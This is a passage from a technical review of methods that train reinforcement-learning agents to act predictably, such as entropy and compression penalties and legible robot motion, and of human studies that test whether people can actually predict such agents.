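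The log π term removes the penalty for randomness in the agent's own choices, as the key-pressing agents from earlier show. For the agent that tosses a coin before every press, the policy and a well-trained sequence model both give each press a probability of one half, so the two logarithms cancel and the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 for the alternating agent, because both give its next press a probability of 1. The agent that copies the lamp is penalized 1 bit per press, because its policy gives the press a probability of 1 while the sequence model, which has no access to the lamp, gives it one half. RPC ranks these three agents the same way. But a partner who can see the lamp can predict the copying agent perfectly and the coin-tossing agent only by chance, so for that partner the penalty should fall on the coin-tossing agent instead.

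SPAC also has a practical problem. The sequence model and the policy keep adapting to each other, so the reward changes throughout training. LZ-SAC, the second method in the paper, avoids this by replacing the sequence model with the LZ4 file compressor, whose rules never change. Its cost is log π plus the number of extra bits that the compressed record needs once the new action joins it:

$$b_t = \text{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau:t})\big) - \text{len}\big(g(a_{t-\tau:t-1})\big),$$

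where g is the compressor. (The paper works with δ, which is minus b.)

These compressors write a record as triples (d, l, c). For each triple, the decompressor goes back d places, copies l symbols, then adds the new symbol c. If nothing matches, d and l are 0. The paper's pseudo-code also sets c to 0 in that case, but a decompressor needs the symbol itself. Suppose actions are digits and each triple takes 10 bits, with 3 each for d and l and 4 for c.

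| | Repeating sequence | Irregular sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First eight actions | 3 7 3 7 3 7 3 7 | 3 7 1 8 0 5 9 2 |
| Triples | (0,0,3) (0,0,7) (2,5,7) | (0,0,3) (0,0,7) (0,0,1) and five more |
| Length | 30 bits | 80 bits |
| Ninth action | 3 | 6 |
| Triples with the ninth action | (0,0,3) (0,0,7) (2,6,3) | the same eight, then (0,0,6) |
| New length | 30 bits | 90 bits |
| Extra bits | 0 | 10 |

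The triple (2,5,7) copies more than the two symbols it starts from, which works because the decompressor can reuse symbols it has just written. With a trade-off weight of 0.1, the ninth action reduces the irregular agent's reward by 1 unit and leaves the repeating agent's reward unchanged, before counting the log π term.

The signal is fairly coarse. If the repeating agent had broken its pattern with a 6, the last triple would have become (2,6,6), still with no extra penalty. The penalty would have come with the tenth action, whatever that was. Real compressors store unmatched stretches in less space than this toy version, but their output also grows in steps.

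A compressor that looks for repeats also misses patterns that don't involve repetition. The sequence 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 contains no repeated stretch, so it compresses no better than an irregular one, though most people could continue it at once. Joint forces are continuous, so Saanum and colleagues multiply each by 100 and round down before compressing. Forces of 0.299 and 0.301 become 29 and 30, which the compressor treats as different symbols, although nobody watching the robot could tell the movements apart.

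### Penalising uncertain states

Predictability-Aware RL, the method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, is about where the agent ends up. It maximises the expected return minus k times the entropy rate of the states. To turn this into something an agent can learn from, they first split the entropy rate into steps. If P_π(x, y) is the probability that an agent with policy π moves from state x to state y, the *local entropy* of x is

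$$l^\pi(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y),$$

the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows the current state and the policy. The next state depends on the past only through the current state, so the entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropies along the agent's path. It looks like an average cost, which reinforcement learning can handle.

There is a catch, though. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action taken, whereas the local entropy also depends on how likely the agent was to take each of the other actions. It changes every time the policy does. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with a *surrogate*,

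$$s(x,u) = -\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y),$$

the uncertainty about the next state for someone who also knows the action u. This depends only on the environment.

The surrogate, averaged over the agent's actions, never exceeds the local entropy. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a mixture of distributions is at least as uncertain as those distributions are on average. For example, a robot on a dry floor might toss a coin to choose between a left and a right corridor. Each action leads to a known place, so the surrogate is 0 for both, but the local entropy is 1 bit.

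A deterministic policy mixes nothing, so for such a policy the two quantities are equal. That is what makes the replacement work. When a cost depends only on state and action, some deterministic policy achieves the lowest long-run average (a standard theorem, under mild conditions). Call that policy π̂, and write h for the true entropy rate and h_s for the surrogate rate. Then for every policy π,

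$$h(\hat\pi) = h_s(\hat\pi) \le h_s(\pi) \le h(\pi).$$

The equality holds because π̂ is deterministic, the first inequality because π̂ minimises the surrogate, and the second because the surrogate is never larger than the true rate. So π̂ also has the lowest true entropy rate. The same argument holds when the task reward is included, as long as the return is also a long-run average, because r − ks is then an ordinary reward.

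However, a policy can minimise the surrogate and still be very random. In a deterministic environment, the surrogate is 0 everywhere, so every policy minimises it and the penalty gives the agent no reason to act less randomly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it partly an advantage, since the penalty steers agents away from uncertain places without directly discouraging exploration. They also warn that an agent may settle on a random policy that is only locally optimal for the surrogate and may not be optimal for the true rate.

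The surrogate works when the uncertainty comes from the environment. In one task, the direct route crosses a slippery patch, where the robot has a 35% chance of spinning to face a random direction, and a longer route avoids it. In another, the robot can switch off a moving obstacle by giving up 0.05 of a reward of 1. Agents trained with the penalty consistently went around the patch and used the switch. The obstacle's position is part of the state, so its movements add to the robot's penalty even when the two are far apart.

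Training goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts for a while and stores what happened.
2. A network learns to predict the average next state from the current state and action.
3. The size of its errors gives an estimate of the surrogate for each step.
4. One critic estimates future reward and another estimates future entropy.
5. The policy moves in the direction that raises the first estimate minus k times the second.

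If the learned transition probabilities are off by at most ε in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences), the error in the surrogate is at most ε log N − ε log ε, where N is the number of states. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.17 bits.

In the step that uses prediction errors, the method assumes that next states follow a bell curve around the predicted average, which makes the entropy a constant plus the logarithm of the variance. This logarithm approaches minus infinity as the next state becomes certain, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the variance itself. They justify this by noting that the logarithm rises whenever the variance does. The two measures therefore rank single steps in the same order, but they can rank paths differently when averaged over many steps. For example, a path with variances of 1 and 1 has a lower average variance than a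 path with variances of 0.01 and 3, but a higher average logarithm.

The penalised walking robots kept to much narrower ranges of movement, even though the penalty should have done nothing. Their physics simulator is deterministic, so the exact surrogate has the same value for every policy. The penalty probably had an effect because the network's errors come from gaps in what it has learned as well as from chance. It predicts familiar movements well and unusual ones badly, so the agent earns more reward by keeping to familiar ones.

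The entropy rates reported for trained agents come from the same network, which receives the action as an input. Those figures therefore don't directly measure randomness in the agent's choice of actions either.

### Actions that a model can reconstruct

You et al. (2025) object to both earlier approaches to simplicity. They argue that limiting the information an agent takes in hurts its performance, and that predicting actions from past actions alone produces large errors because the predictor has no access to the state. Their method, Trajectory Entropy RL, uses the states in the prediction. The aim is to lower H(a | z), the uncertainty about the whole sequence of actions given the sequence of encoded states.

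The true distribution p(a | z) is unknown, so they train a predictor q to approximate it. Adding and subtracting log q in the definition of entropy gives

$$H(a\mid z) = -\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(a\mid z)] - D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(a\mid z)].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is the average of log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the predictor is exactly right, so dropping it leaves an upper bound on the entropy. For example, if an agent picks A nine times in ten, the entropy of its choice is 0.47 bits. A predictor that expects A half the time scores 1 bit, and the divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits. The paper sometimes calls the result a lower bound, but the method needs an upper bound, because the entropy can't stay above it when training pushes it down.

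The predictor then works through the sequence one action at a time:

$$q(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T}) = \prod_t q(a_t\mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}).$$

So it guesses each action from the previous action and from the encoded states before and after. The agent's reward becomes

$$r^*_t = r_t + \alpha\log q(a_t\mid z_t, z_{t+1}, a_{t-1}),$$

which is higher the more probable the predictor considered the action. The policy, the encoder and the predictor train together, so the encoder also has an incentive to keep those features of the state that give the action away.

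The state after the action, z_{t+1}, is the weak point because it can reveal an action that no bystander could have forecast, as the agents' positions in the corridor can. In simulated walking, the next state includes the joints' new speeds, which probably reveal a good deal about the forces that produced them.

The gaits may have become more cyclical largely because of the slack in the bound. The agent's penalty is the true entropy plus the divergence, which measures what the predictor has failed to learn. Even if the next state completely determines the action, a network of limited size trained on a changing policy will learn repetitive behaviour sooner than erratic behaviour, so the agent is penalised less when its behaviour is easy to learn. If this explanation is right, the method resembles Predictability-Aware RL more than the formulas suggest, and its effect depends on the network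 as well as on the measure.

The penalty works against a bonus for randomness, because You and colleagues keep SAC's policy entropy term, which has its own weight, β. At the start of training, β was 0.1, while α was 0.0001 in one task and 0.00001 in the other five. β adapts during training, so the ratio would have changed. Still, raising α from 0.0001 to 0.01 in a walking task halved the compressed size of the trajectories, so the penalty has an effect when it is large enough.

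### Randomness that escapes the penalties

Each of the last two methods misses something the other captures. Suppose two robots can step left or right. One always chooses left, and the other tosses a fair coin at every step. On a dry floor they always move as intended, and on a slippery floor they move the opposite way one time in ten. The table gives each quantity in bits per step, assuming ideal models.

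| Robot | Floor | Uncertainty about the next position | Surrogate (Predictability-Aware RL) | Uncertainty about the action once the next position is known (Trajectory Entropy RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | slippery | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | slippery | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The third column is the one that matters to a bystander. On the dry floor, the coin-tossing robot is as unpredictable as it can be, yet both penalties are 0. In general, the uncertainty about the next position is the surrogate plus the mutual information between the action and the next position, so the surrogate leaves out the mutual information. Trajectory Entropy RL leaves it out too, because it penalises only the randomness in the agent's choice that the next position does *not* reveal. Neither method penalises the agent's own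 randomness when it shows in its movements, which is what would surprise someone standing nearby.

RPC and SPAC also do not penalize an agent that chooses its actions by coin toss, because their penalty terms cancel. LZ-SAC is a partial exception. A compressor needs many extra bits to encode a random sequence, which adds a penalty, but the log π term offsets some or all of it, depending on the units.

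This matters less in practice than in theory, because a task reward usually favours some actions over others, which by itself makes the policy less random. Researchers can also remove the remaining randomness after training by having the agent always take the mean of its action distribution. Saanum and colleagues tested their agents mainly this way, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested theirs both with and without this step. For a designer who wants a predictable agent, taking the mean may matter as much as the choice of penalty.

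### Starting from the observer

All four methods measure predictability with a model that is part of the agent's training. Several papers from 2026 start from the point of view of someone other than the agent, though none directly extends the four methods.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a point on the ground. It can't hover, so it has to keep turning, and its only action is to set its bank angle. A separate program receives the bank commands and nothing else, and estimates the aircraft's position and velocity from them. The aircraft earns a reward for being close to the point and a further reward that grows as the estimate becomes more accurate:

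$$r = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{R_0^2}\right)\Delta t + \exp\!\left(-\frac{e^\top \Sigma\, e}{R_1^2}\right)\Delta t.$$

Here d is the distance to the point, e is the error of the estimate, Σ is a matrix that weights the components of e, Δt is the length of a time step, and R_0 and R_1 set how quickly the rewards fall off.

A thought experiment shows why the second term is needed. An aircraft that circles the point at a constant bank angle could score well on the task, and its actions would be so simple that both a compressor and a sequence model could encode them in very few bits. But because the commands stay the same all the way round, an observer could infer from them that the aircraft is on the circle but not where on it. In simulation, the extra reward produced a policy that was easier to track, with little loss on the task.

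The observer in this study is unlike most people who work near a machine, who can see where it is and want to know what it will do. The estimating program is also given the aircraft's policy and flight dynamics in advance, which is an unusual advantage. Still, the example shows that a penalty on complex actions can remove the variation that an observer learns from.

*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) aims to make an agent's behaviour legible. The agent keeps a model of an observer who watches its actions and infers which policy it is following. Training favours actions that keep the inferred policy close to the real one. In a grid with coloured cells, an agent whose goal is to walk over red cells avoids the other colours, because stepping on them would suggest a different goal. It takes wider detours when the trade-off weight is larger. An entropy penalty would not encourage these detours, because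 a straight path across the wrong colours is just as regular.

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues trained agents to make the outcome of an encounter predictable. They first had 96 people play a game in which one player controls the speed of a pedestrian and the other the speed of a vehicle as both approach the same crossing. They trained a network on 3,456 of these encounters to estimate at every moment how likely each outcome was, and called the entropy of this estimate *game entropy*. It fell quickly when one player clearly yielded and the other went ahead, and it stayed high until late in encounters that ended in a collision. They then prompted large language models with three principles, one of which was to make outcomes predictable, and distilled the results into lightweight policies that played with people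 in real time.

Game entropy is a property of the pair, not of the agent alone. A car that brakes early and visibly lowers it, but a car that holds a constant speed may not if the pedestrian does the same. Low game entropy seems closer to what people need at a crossing than regular movement is. But the policies that played with people also used the other two principles, one about complementary willingness to yield and one about who has the advantage, so the improvement that Yang and colleagues report is not evidence that predictable outcomes help on their own.

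*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that computational accounts of predictability often assume that the observer and the robot judge movements by the same criteria. It proposes instead that people demonstrate how they would expect the robot to reach a known goal. A statistical model of these demonstrations then scores how expected any new movement is. People can also correct or interrupt the robot while it works. Movements that they leave alone or correct count as examples of what they expect, and movements that they interrupt count as examples of what they don't.

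Such a score could replace c in the common formula, and it would penalise random choices that people can see. The score would also depend on who gave the demonstrations and in what setting. The paper treats it as a proxy and recommends checking it against how predictable people say the robot is, how accurately they anticipate its movements and how often they intervene.

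## Can people predict a low-entropy agent?

A low-entropy agent is not necessarily easy for people to predict. The entropy-based methods measure predictability with a network or a file compressor, but people guess what an agent will do from its apparent goal and what would be a sensible way to reach it.

Suppose an agent behaves according to the probabilities p while a person expects the probabilities q. Like the predictor's score in Trajectory Entropy RL, the person's average surprise is the agent's entropy plus a divergence:

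$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A penalty on entropy pushes H(p) down, but the divergence, which reflects how wrong the person's expectations are, may stay large or even grow.

For example, a visitor expects a robot to leave a room by the right door because it is closer, and gives the left door a probability of only 5%. A robot that always uses the left door has an entropy of 0, but it surprises the visitor by log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but it surprises the visitor by only 2.2 bits on average. A colleague who has watched both robots for a week would find the first one more predictable.

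### Expected motion and revealing motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that predictability and legibility are different properties and often conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

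Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics and experiments in full. They assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. A cost C[ξ] assigns a number to each path ξ, for instance its length, and

$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi]),$$

so the cheapest path to the goal is the most predictable one.

For legibility, suppose the robot's hand started at S and has now reached Q. The observer's probability that it is heading for G is

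$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G).$$

V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was at the start, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) that favours early moments:

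$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}.$$

In a simple example, two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand and 10 cm apart, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right. The robot is reaching for the right-hand cup. The cost is the path length in centimetres, and the observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target. The observer's belief then depends only on how much closer the hand has come to each cup.

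| Path to the right cup | Length | Belief in the right cup once the hand is 10 cm forward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 40.3 cm | 60% |
| Swings 7.5 cm to the right, then heads for the cup | 42.6 cm | 92% |

The curved path reveals the goal much sooner, but to someone who already knows the goal, it is about a tenth as probable as the straight path, because e^(−2.3) is about 0.1. If the cups stood 40 cm apart, the straight path would raise the observer's belief to over 99% at the same point, so curving the path would add little.

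An entropy penalty would not favour either path, just as it would not encourage the detours in the coloured grid.

The 2013 experiment tested whether people notice the difference. The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, or a person reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, they designed one path that scored higher on the predictability formula and one that scored higher on the legibility formula. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

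The more predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. People's guesses earned a mean score of 6.75 for speed and correctness on the more legible paths, against 5.73 on the predictable ones and about 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The difference in matching expectations also depended on the character, and was clear for the dot. For the human arm, Dragan and Srinivasa count it as confirmed but print a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint.

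HERB was a clear exception, because its supposedly predictable path matched expectations no better than the exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, they got five different answers or reasons. One person thought its large hand would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. An agent with a single regular habit could match only some of these people's expectations, however low its entropy.

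Exaggeration also has limits. The legibility formula can favour ever wider detours because it assumes the observer keeps comparing the same two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore capped how inefficient the path could be and tried seven caps on 297 people. Legibility rose as the cap increased to 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident of the right goal at a cap of 40 than at the highest cap, 320, where more of them suspected the robot was heading for neither object. People can infer the goal from a detour only while they still believe the robot is being roughly efficient.

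### When people have to respond

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with a robot, which is harder than watching a video of one. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three motion programs, in a sequence that varied. The "predictable" program reached efficiently, and the "legible" one exaggerated the direction of its reach. The "functional" program reached the cup without collisions, but often by a winding route. The main comparison used a tea order in which the two possible cups stood close together.

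Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with the legible program than with the predictable one, and 17 of the 18 were faster with the legible program. They took significantly longer with the functional program than with either of the others. Twelve preferred the legible program overall. The legible and predictable programs did about equally well when the cups were far apart.

The benefit for the whole task is less certain. Fifteen participants finished sooner with legible than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant. Some guessed the cup early and then lost time by looking back at the robot to check. Ratings of fluency and trust were also higher for legible motion, but not significantly. The study's support for the claim that legible motion makes coordination more fluent therefore comes mostly from how quickly people identified the cup and which program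 they preferred.

The functional program made the robot behave regularly, but people couldn't read its behaviour. Its planner is random, so the researchers generated a few paths for each reach and deliberately chose the one with the lowest legibility score. The robot then followed that path every time, so someone who had memorised it could have predicted the movement perfectly. Participants nevertheless thought the robot was picking cups at random, searching, or trying to trick them. One said it seemed to have "a mind of its own". Choosing the least legible path makes the comparison somewhat unfair to functional planning, but it doesn't weaken the point about entropy, because all three programs were equally repeatable.

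Participants also tended to rate the legible program as more *predictable* than the predictable one, and their ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91 across all programs. Some described the exaggerated reach as direct and the efficient one as inefficient. The researchers then asked 16 people online which motion matched their expectations, without giving them a task to coordinate. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. People who call an agent predictable sometimes seem to mean that it was easy to work with.

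The decisions people have to make determine what a robot needs to make legible. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 metres wide while a robot came the other way. One program made the robot's destination as clear as possible. In a hallway, the efficient path to the far end can't be confused with a path to the near end, so this motion is both the most predictable and the most legible about the destination. But pedestrians need to know which side the robot will pass on far more than they need to know its destination.

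Three other programs signalled a passing side. One used a side the researchers had assigned at random, and the other two adapted to the person. A fifth program avoided collisions without signalling.

| Program | Rated competence (out of 9) | How long before the closest point a comfortable gap was secure | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals its destination | 4.6 | 0.1 s | 9% |
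| Signals nothing | 5.1 | 0.3 s | 14% |
| Signals a side assigned at random | 5.1 | 1.2 s | 18% |
| Signals the side the person is less likely to take | 5.7 | 1.2 s | 19% |
| Reinforces whichever side is emerging | 5.8 | 1.6 s | 23% |

The third column gives the time from when the predicted gap between person and robot last rose above 0.8 metres until they were closest. Goyal and colleagues added this measure after the experiment, so it needs confirmation. The planned measures support the same conclusion, though. People changed speed most abruptly next to the robot that signalled its destination, and they complained that it ignored where they were.

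Plots of the robots' paths show that the destination program kept to a narrow track, while the program that reinforced the emerging side swerved earliest and widest. Goyal and colleagues did not calculate entropy, but a penalty on varied movement would probably have favoured the destination program, even though people found its robot the hardest to pass.

The robot that picked its side at random helps to separate the effect of signalling from the effect of courtesy. People still resolved the encounter early with this robot, so a clear signal seems to be useful in itself. They did not rate this robot as more competent than the one that gave no signal. They rated the adaptive robots higher, but those robots also did more of the avoiding, and people may simply have liked being given room.

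Much of this did not show up in self-reports. Participants' answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was heading did not differ significantly between programs. In a second study, 45 other people walked the hallway while answering questions about a recording. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly between programs, but they still reached a secure gap earlier with the two adaptive programs than with the one that signalled nothing.

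### Training towards a person's expectations

A designer can also make the divergence part of the training goal. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, call behaviour explicable when it agrees with what a person expects of an agent whose goal they know. Their method looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_\pi(\tau)\,\|\,p_H(\tau)\big).$$

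p_π(τ) is the probability that the agent produces the trajectory τ, p_H(τ) is the probability the person would assign to it, and λ is the trade-off weight. The person may be wrong about how the world works, and may also want the agent to pursue the goal differently.

The method doesn't need to separate these two sources of disagreement. People watch pairs of short clips and choose the one that better matches their expectations. A network learns from their choices to assign a score u to each step, which stands in for the logarithm of the person's probability for the action and the state that follows. With some approximation, the reward for a step becomes

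$$r + \lambda\big[u + H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

Both entropies have a plus sign, the opposite of an entropy penalty, because u is already low wherever the person is unsure what will happen. If the person's expectations are exactly right, the three terms in the bracket cancel on average. An agent can therefore cross a slippery patch without penalty if people know the patch is slippery and expect the agent to cross it. Predictability-Aware RL would penalise the same crossing whatever people expected.

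Matching expectations can still make an agent hard to predict. Suppose a person thinks an agent is equally likely to turn left or right. If it always turns left, the divergence is 1 bit, and if it turns at random with equal odds, the divergence is 0. The method therefore favours random turns, although the person would soon learn to expect a left turn from an agent that always made one. Gong and Zhang assume that people's mistaken beliefs don't easily change as they watch. That is reasonable for a brief encounter or a stubborn bias, but less so for a long working relationship. An early study of how people get used to robot motion found that familiarity helps, though with severe limits.

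Their driving experiment involved a persistent bias of this kind. In the simulation, a car was driving in sleet when the car ahead suddenly slowed down. Of 14 people whose answers passed a check, 12 expected the brakes to work well on the slippery road. An agent trained only on the task reward changed lanes immediately, while one trained only on people's expectations braked and came dangerously close to the car in front. The explicable agent braked first, then changed lanes.

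Eleven new participants rated the explicable agent 7.6 out of 10 on average, against 5.9 for the agent that only braked and 5.0 for the one that changed lanes immediately. The sample is small, and the participants reported which behaviour they preferred without trying to predict what the agents would do.

With this method, the agent can also act against an observer's expectations when meeting them would lower its return too much. In two simulated navigation tasks, an artificial observer predicted that the agent would cross sand. The agent did so when crossing only lowered its return, by about 1%, but took another route when it was likely to get stuck.

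### Conventions that people don't know

People can assume that a robot doing a physical task will tend to take an efficient path, but they have less basis for predicting an agent's moves in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to stack cards in the right order, for up to 25 points. They can communicate only through a small set of hints, such as pointing out all the cards of one colour in a partner's hand.

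Suppose an agent always gives a colour hint when it wants its partner to play the newest card. A partner who knows this convention can read the hint without uncertainty. A newcomer takes it as information about colour and may play the wrong card, even though the agent is just as consistent with both partners.

Something like this may happen with real agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes a learned agent designed to cooperate with partners it has not trained with, and people averaged 15.75 points with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues measured an average of 23.9 when an agent of this type played with a copy of itself (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). Unknown conventions probably explain only part of the gap, because people also make mistakes with each other. Pairs of human players on one online platform average 17, according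 to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

In a 2021 experiment, Siu and colleagues compared the learned Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses conventions common among human players. People rated the Other-Play agent poorly, and the results suggested that people don't necessarily prefer a partner that scores higher. This fits the idea that consistent conventions can be hard to understand, but the evidence isn't strong. In the 2025 experiment, with 241 participants, people rated the two agents similarly.

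Some of the highest ratings in the 2025 results went to agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method that starts from a policy that relies on the state of the game and uses no conventions. People evidently don't object to learned partners as such. They may have found these agents easier to interpret, but the agents also played very well with copies of themselves, so skill could explain part of their ratings.

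Siu and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of an agent's actions correlated with people's ratings of its teamwork. Each participant played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. The researchers calculated entropy from games between AI agents, and the teamwork rating combined six items, including "The bot is predictable". Higher entropy went with *better* ratings (r = 0.30) when they left out an agent that played at random, but there was no significant relationship when they included it.

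They suggest that people may like varied partners in Hanabi but might want highly repetitive ones in, say, manufacturing. But the correlation is weak evidence against low-entropy training, because it rests on seven agents, none of them trained for low entropy. The measure also doesn't account for the situation in which an agent acts, so an agent with a fixed response to each situation, like the one that copies the lamp, could still score high.

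People reacted strongly to moves that looked senseless. Across agents, each one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discarded a card it should have known was playable was associated with a 9-point drop on the 35-point teamwork rating. Participants could also press a button to flag a questionable move. Of the flags they raised after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card it should have known was unplayable.

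Such blunders add little entropy. If an agent blunders at random on 1% of its moves, the uncertainty about whether its next move will be a blunder is only about 0.08 bits. If it blunders reliably in one recurring situation, an observer who knows the habit has no uncertainty. Yet people seem to judge a partner largely by whether its moves make sense.

### What a test with people should measure

None of the papers that introduced the four entropy-based methods reports a test with people, so they don't show whether people find the agents easier to predict.

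A direct test would ask people, before each action, how likely they think each option is. Their average surprise, in bits, is the mean of −log₂ of the probability they gave to the action the agent took. Subtracting the agent's entropy, calculated given what the participants can see, leaves the divergence. Researchers could then see whether a larger trade-off weight reduces people's surprise or merely shifts it from entropy to divergence. People are not very good at stating probabilities, so asking them to pick one option and rate their confidence might work better. For continuous movement, participants could draw the path they expect, as in the 2013 experiment. Legibility needs a separate measurement, such as how soon people correctly name the agent's goal.

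The timing of predictions also matters, because those made at the first encounter show whether the behaviour matches what people already expect, while those made after practice show whether people can learn it. An entropy penalty could plausibly make the behaviour easier to learn without bringing it any closer to what people expect at first.

Questionnaires can add to these measures but shouldn't replace them, because participants in the tea experiment confused predictable with helpful. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales for how cooperative people find a partner, using data from 409 participants. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that researchers also record surprise, coordination and protective withdrawal, such as pulling back from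 a robot. It warns that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials. Average entropy could easily hide that lunge, so a test should report the worst moments as well as the mean.

The comparison group should include an agent that was trained without the penalty and always takes its mean action. If people predict that agent just as well, the penalty has done little to make agents more predictable to them. The study would probably need a large sample, because the effects in the 2013 study were small even though the researchers had designed the paths to differ.

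## When does a preference for simple behaviour lower an agent's reward?

A penalty on complex behaviour can't raise the highest return a task allows, so an agent that learned perfectly would do at least as well without it. The penalty may still help an agent find a good policy.

The most that such an agent can lose is easy to work out. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy, C(π) its total complexity cost, π* the policy with the highest return, and π_α the policy that maximises J − αC. By definition, π_α does at least as well as π* once both pay the penalty, so

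$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\alpha) \;\le\; \alpha\,\big[C(\pi^*) - C(\pi_\alpha)\big].$$

The loss is at most the trade-off weight times the complexity that the agent gives up. If the best policy is already as simple as any other, the agent loses nothing. (None of the tasks below has an opponent, as poker does.)

### Walking and sorting

Good policies for walking are already fairly simple. After each stride the body returns to almost the same position, so the forces that worked for the last stride should work for the next.

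Saanum and colleagues tested this idea by letting each agent choose its first 15 actions normally, then having a sequence model or compressor generate the rest without access to the state. With the LZ4 compressor, this meant favouring whichever next action would add least to the compressed file. In the cheetah and walker tasks, where a two-legged robot has to run, these actions earned more reward than random ones and came close to those of a model trained on successful behaviour. So in running, continuing a pattern is a decent first guess at what to do. In the swimming task, the trained model did worse than random actions after 15 normal actions, and did better only after 25.

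Whether a penalty lowers reward also depends on how it measures simplicity. In a small navigation task from the same paper, the shortest path alternates between up and right. LZ-SAC and SPAC, which look for patterns in the sequence of actions, took that path. MIRACLE, an older method that penalises mutual information between state and action, tended to go all the way up and then right.

A preference for simple behaviour lowers reward more when the right action depends on a detail that changes every time. Suppose a robot sorts parcels into eight bins. Each parcel's label names its bin, and all eight are equally likely. If the robot reads every label, it always picks the right bin, and its choice carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the label.

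Now suppose a designer caps the mutual information between label and choice at 1 bit. The robot does best if it spreads its errors evenly over the seven wrong bins. If it errs with probability e, the mutual information is

$$I = 3 - h(e) - e\log_2 7, \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

Setting I to 1 gives e ≈ 0.37, so the robot can choose the right bin at most about 63% of the time. It could reach that accuracy, for example, by reading the label on 57% of parcels and picking from all eight bins at random for the rest.

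| Cap on information | Best success rate | Uncertainty about that robot's choice for someone who sees the label | Best success rate if the same label always leads to the same bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 bits | 100% |
| 2 bits | 86% | 1 bit | 62.5% |
| 1 bit | 63% | 2 bits | 25% |
| 0 bits | 12.5% | anything from 0 to 3 bits | 12.5% |

The third column shows that the cap makes the robot less predictable to a colleague who sees the label. Without the cap, that colleague knows exactly where the parcel will go. With a cap of 1 bit, 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The robot could stay predictable under the cap by, for instance, putting parcels for bin 2 in bin 2 and everything else in bin 1, but then it would be right only a quarter of the time. Training that maximises reward under the cap will therefore favour the erratic robot, which is right more often.

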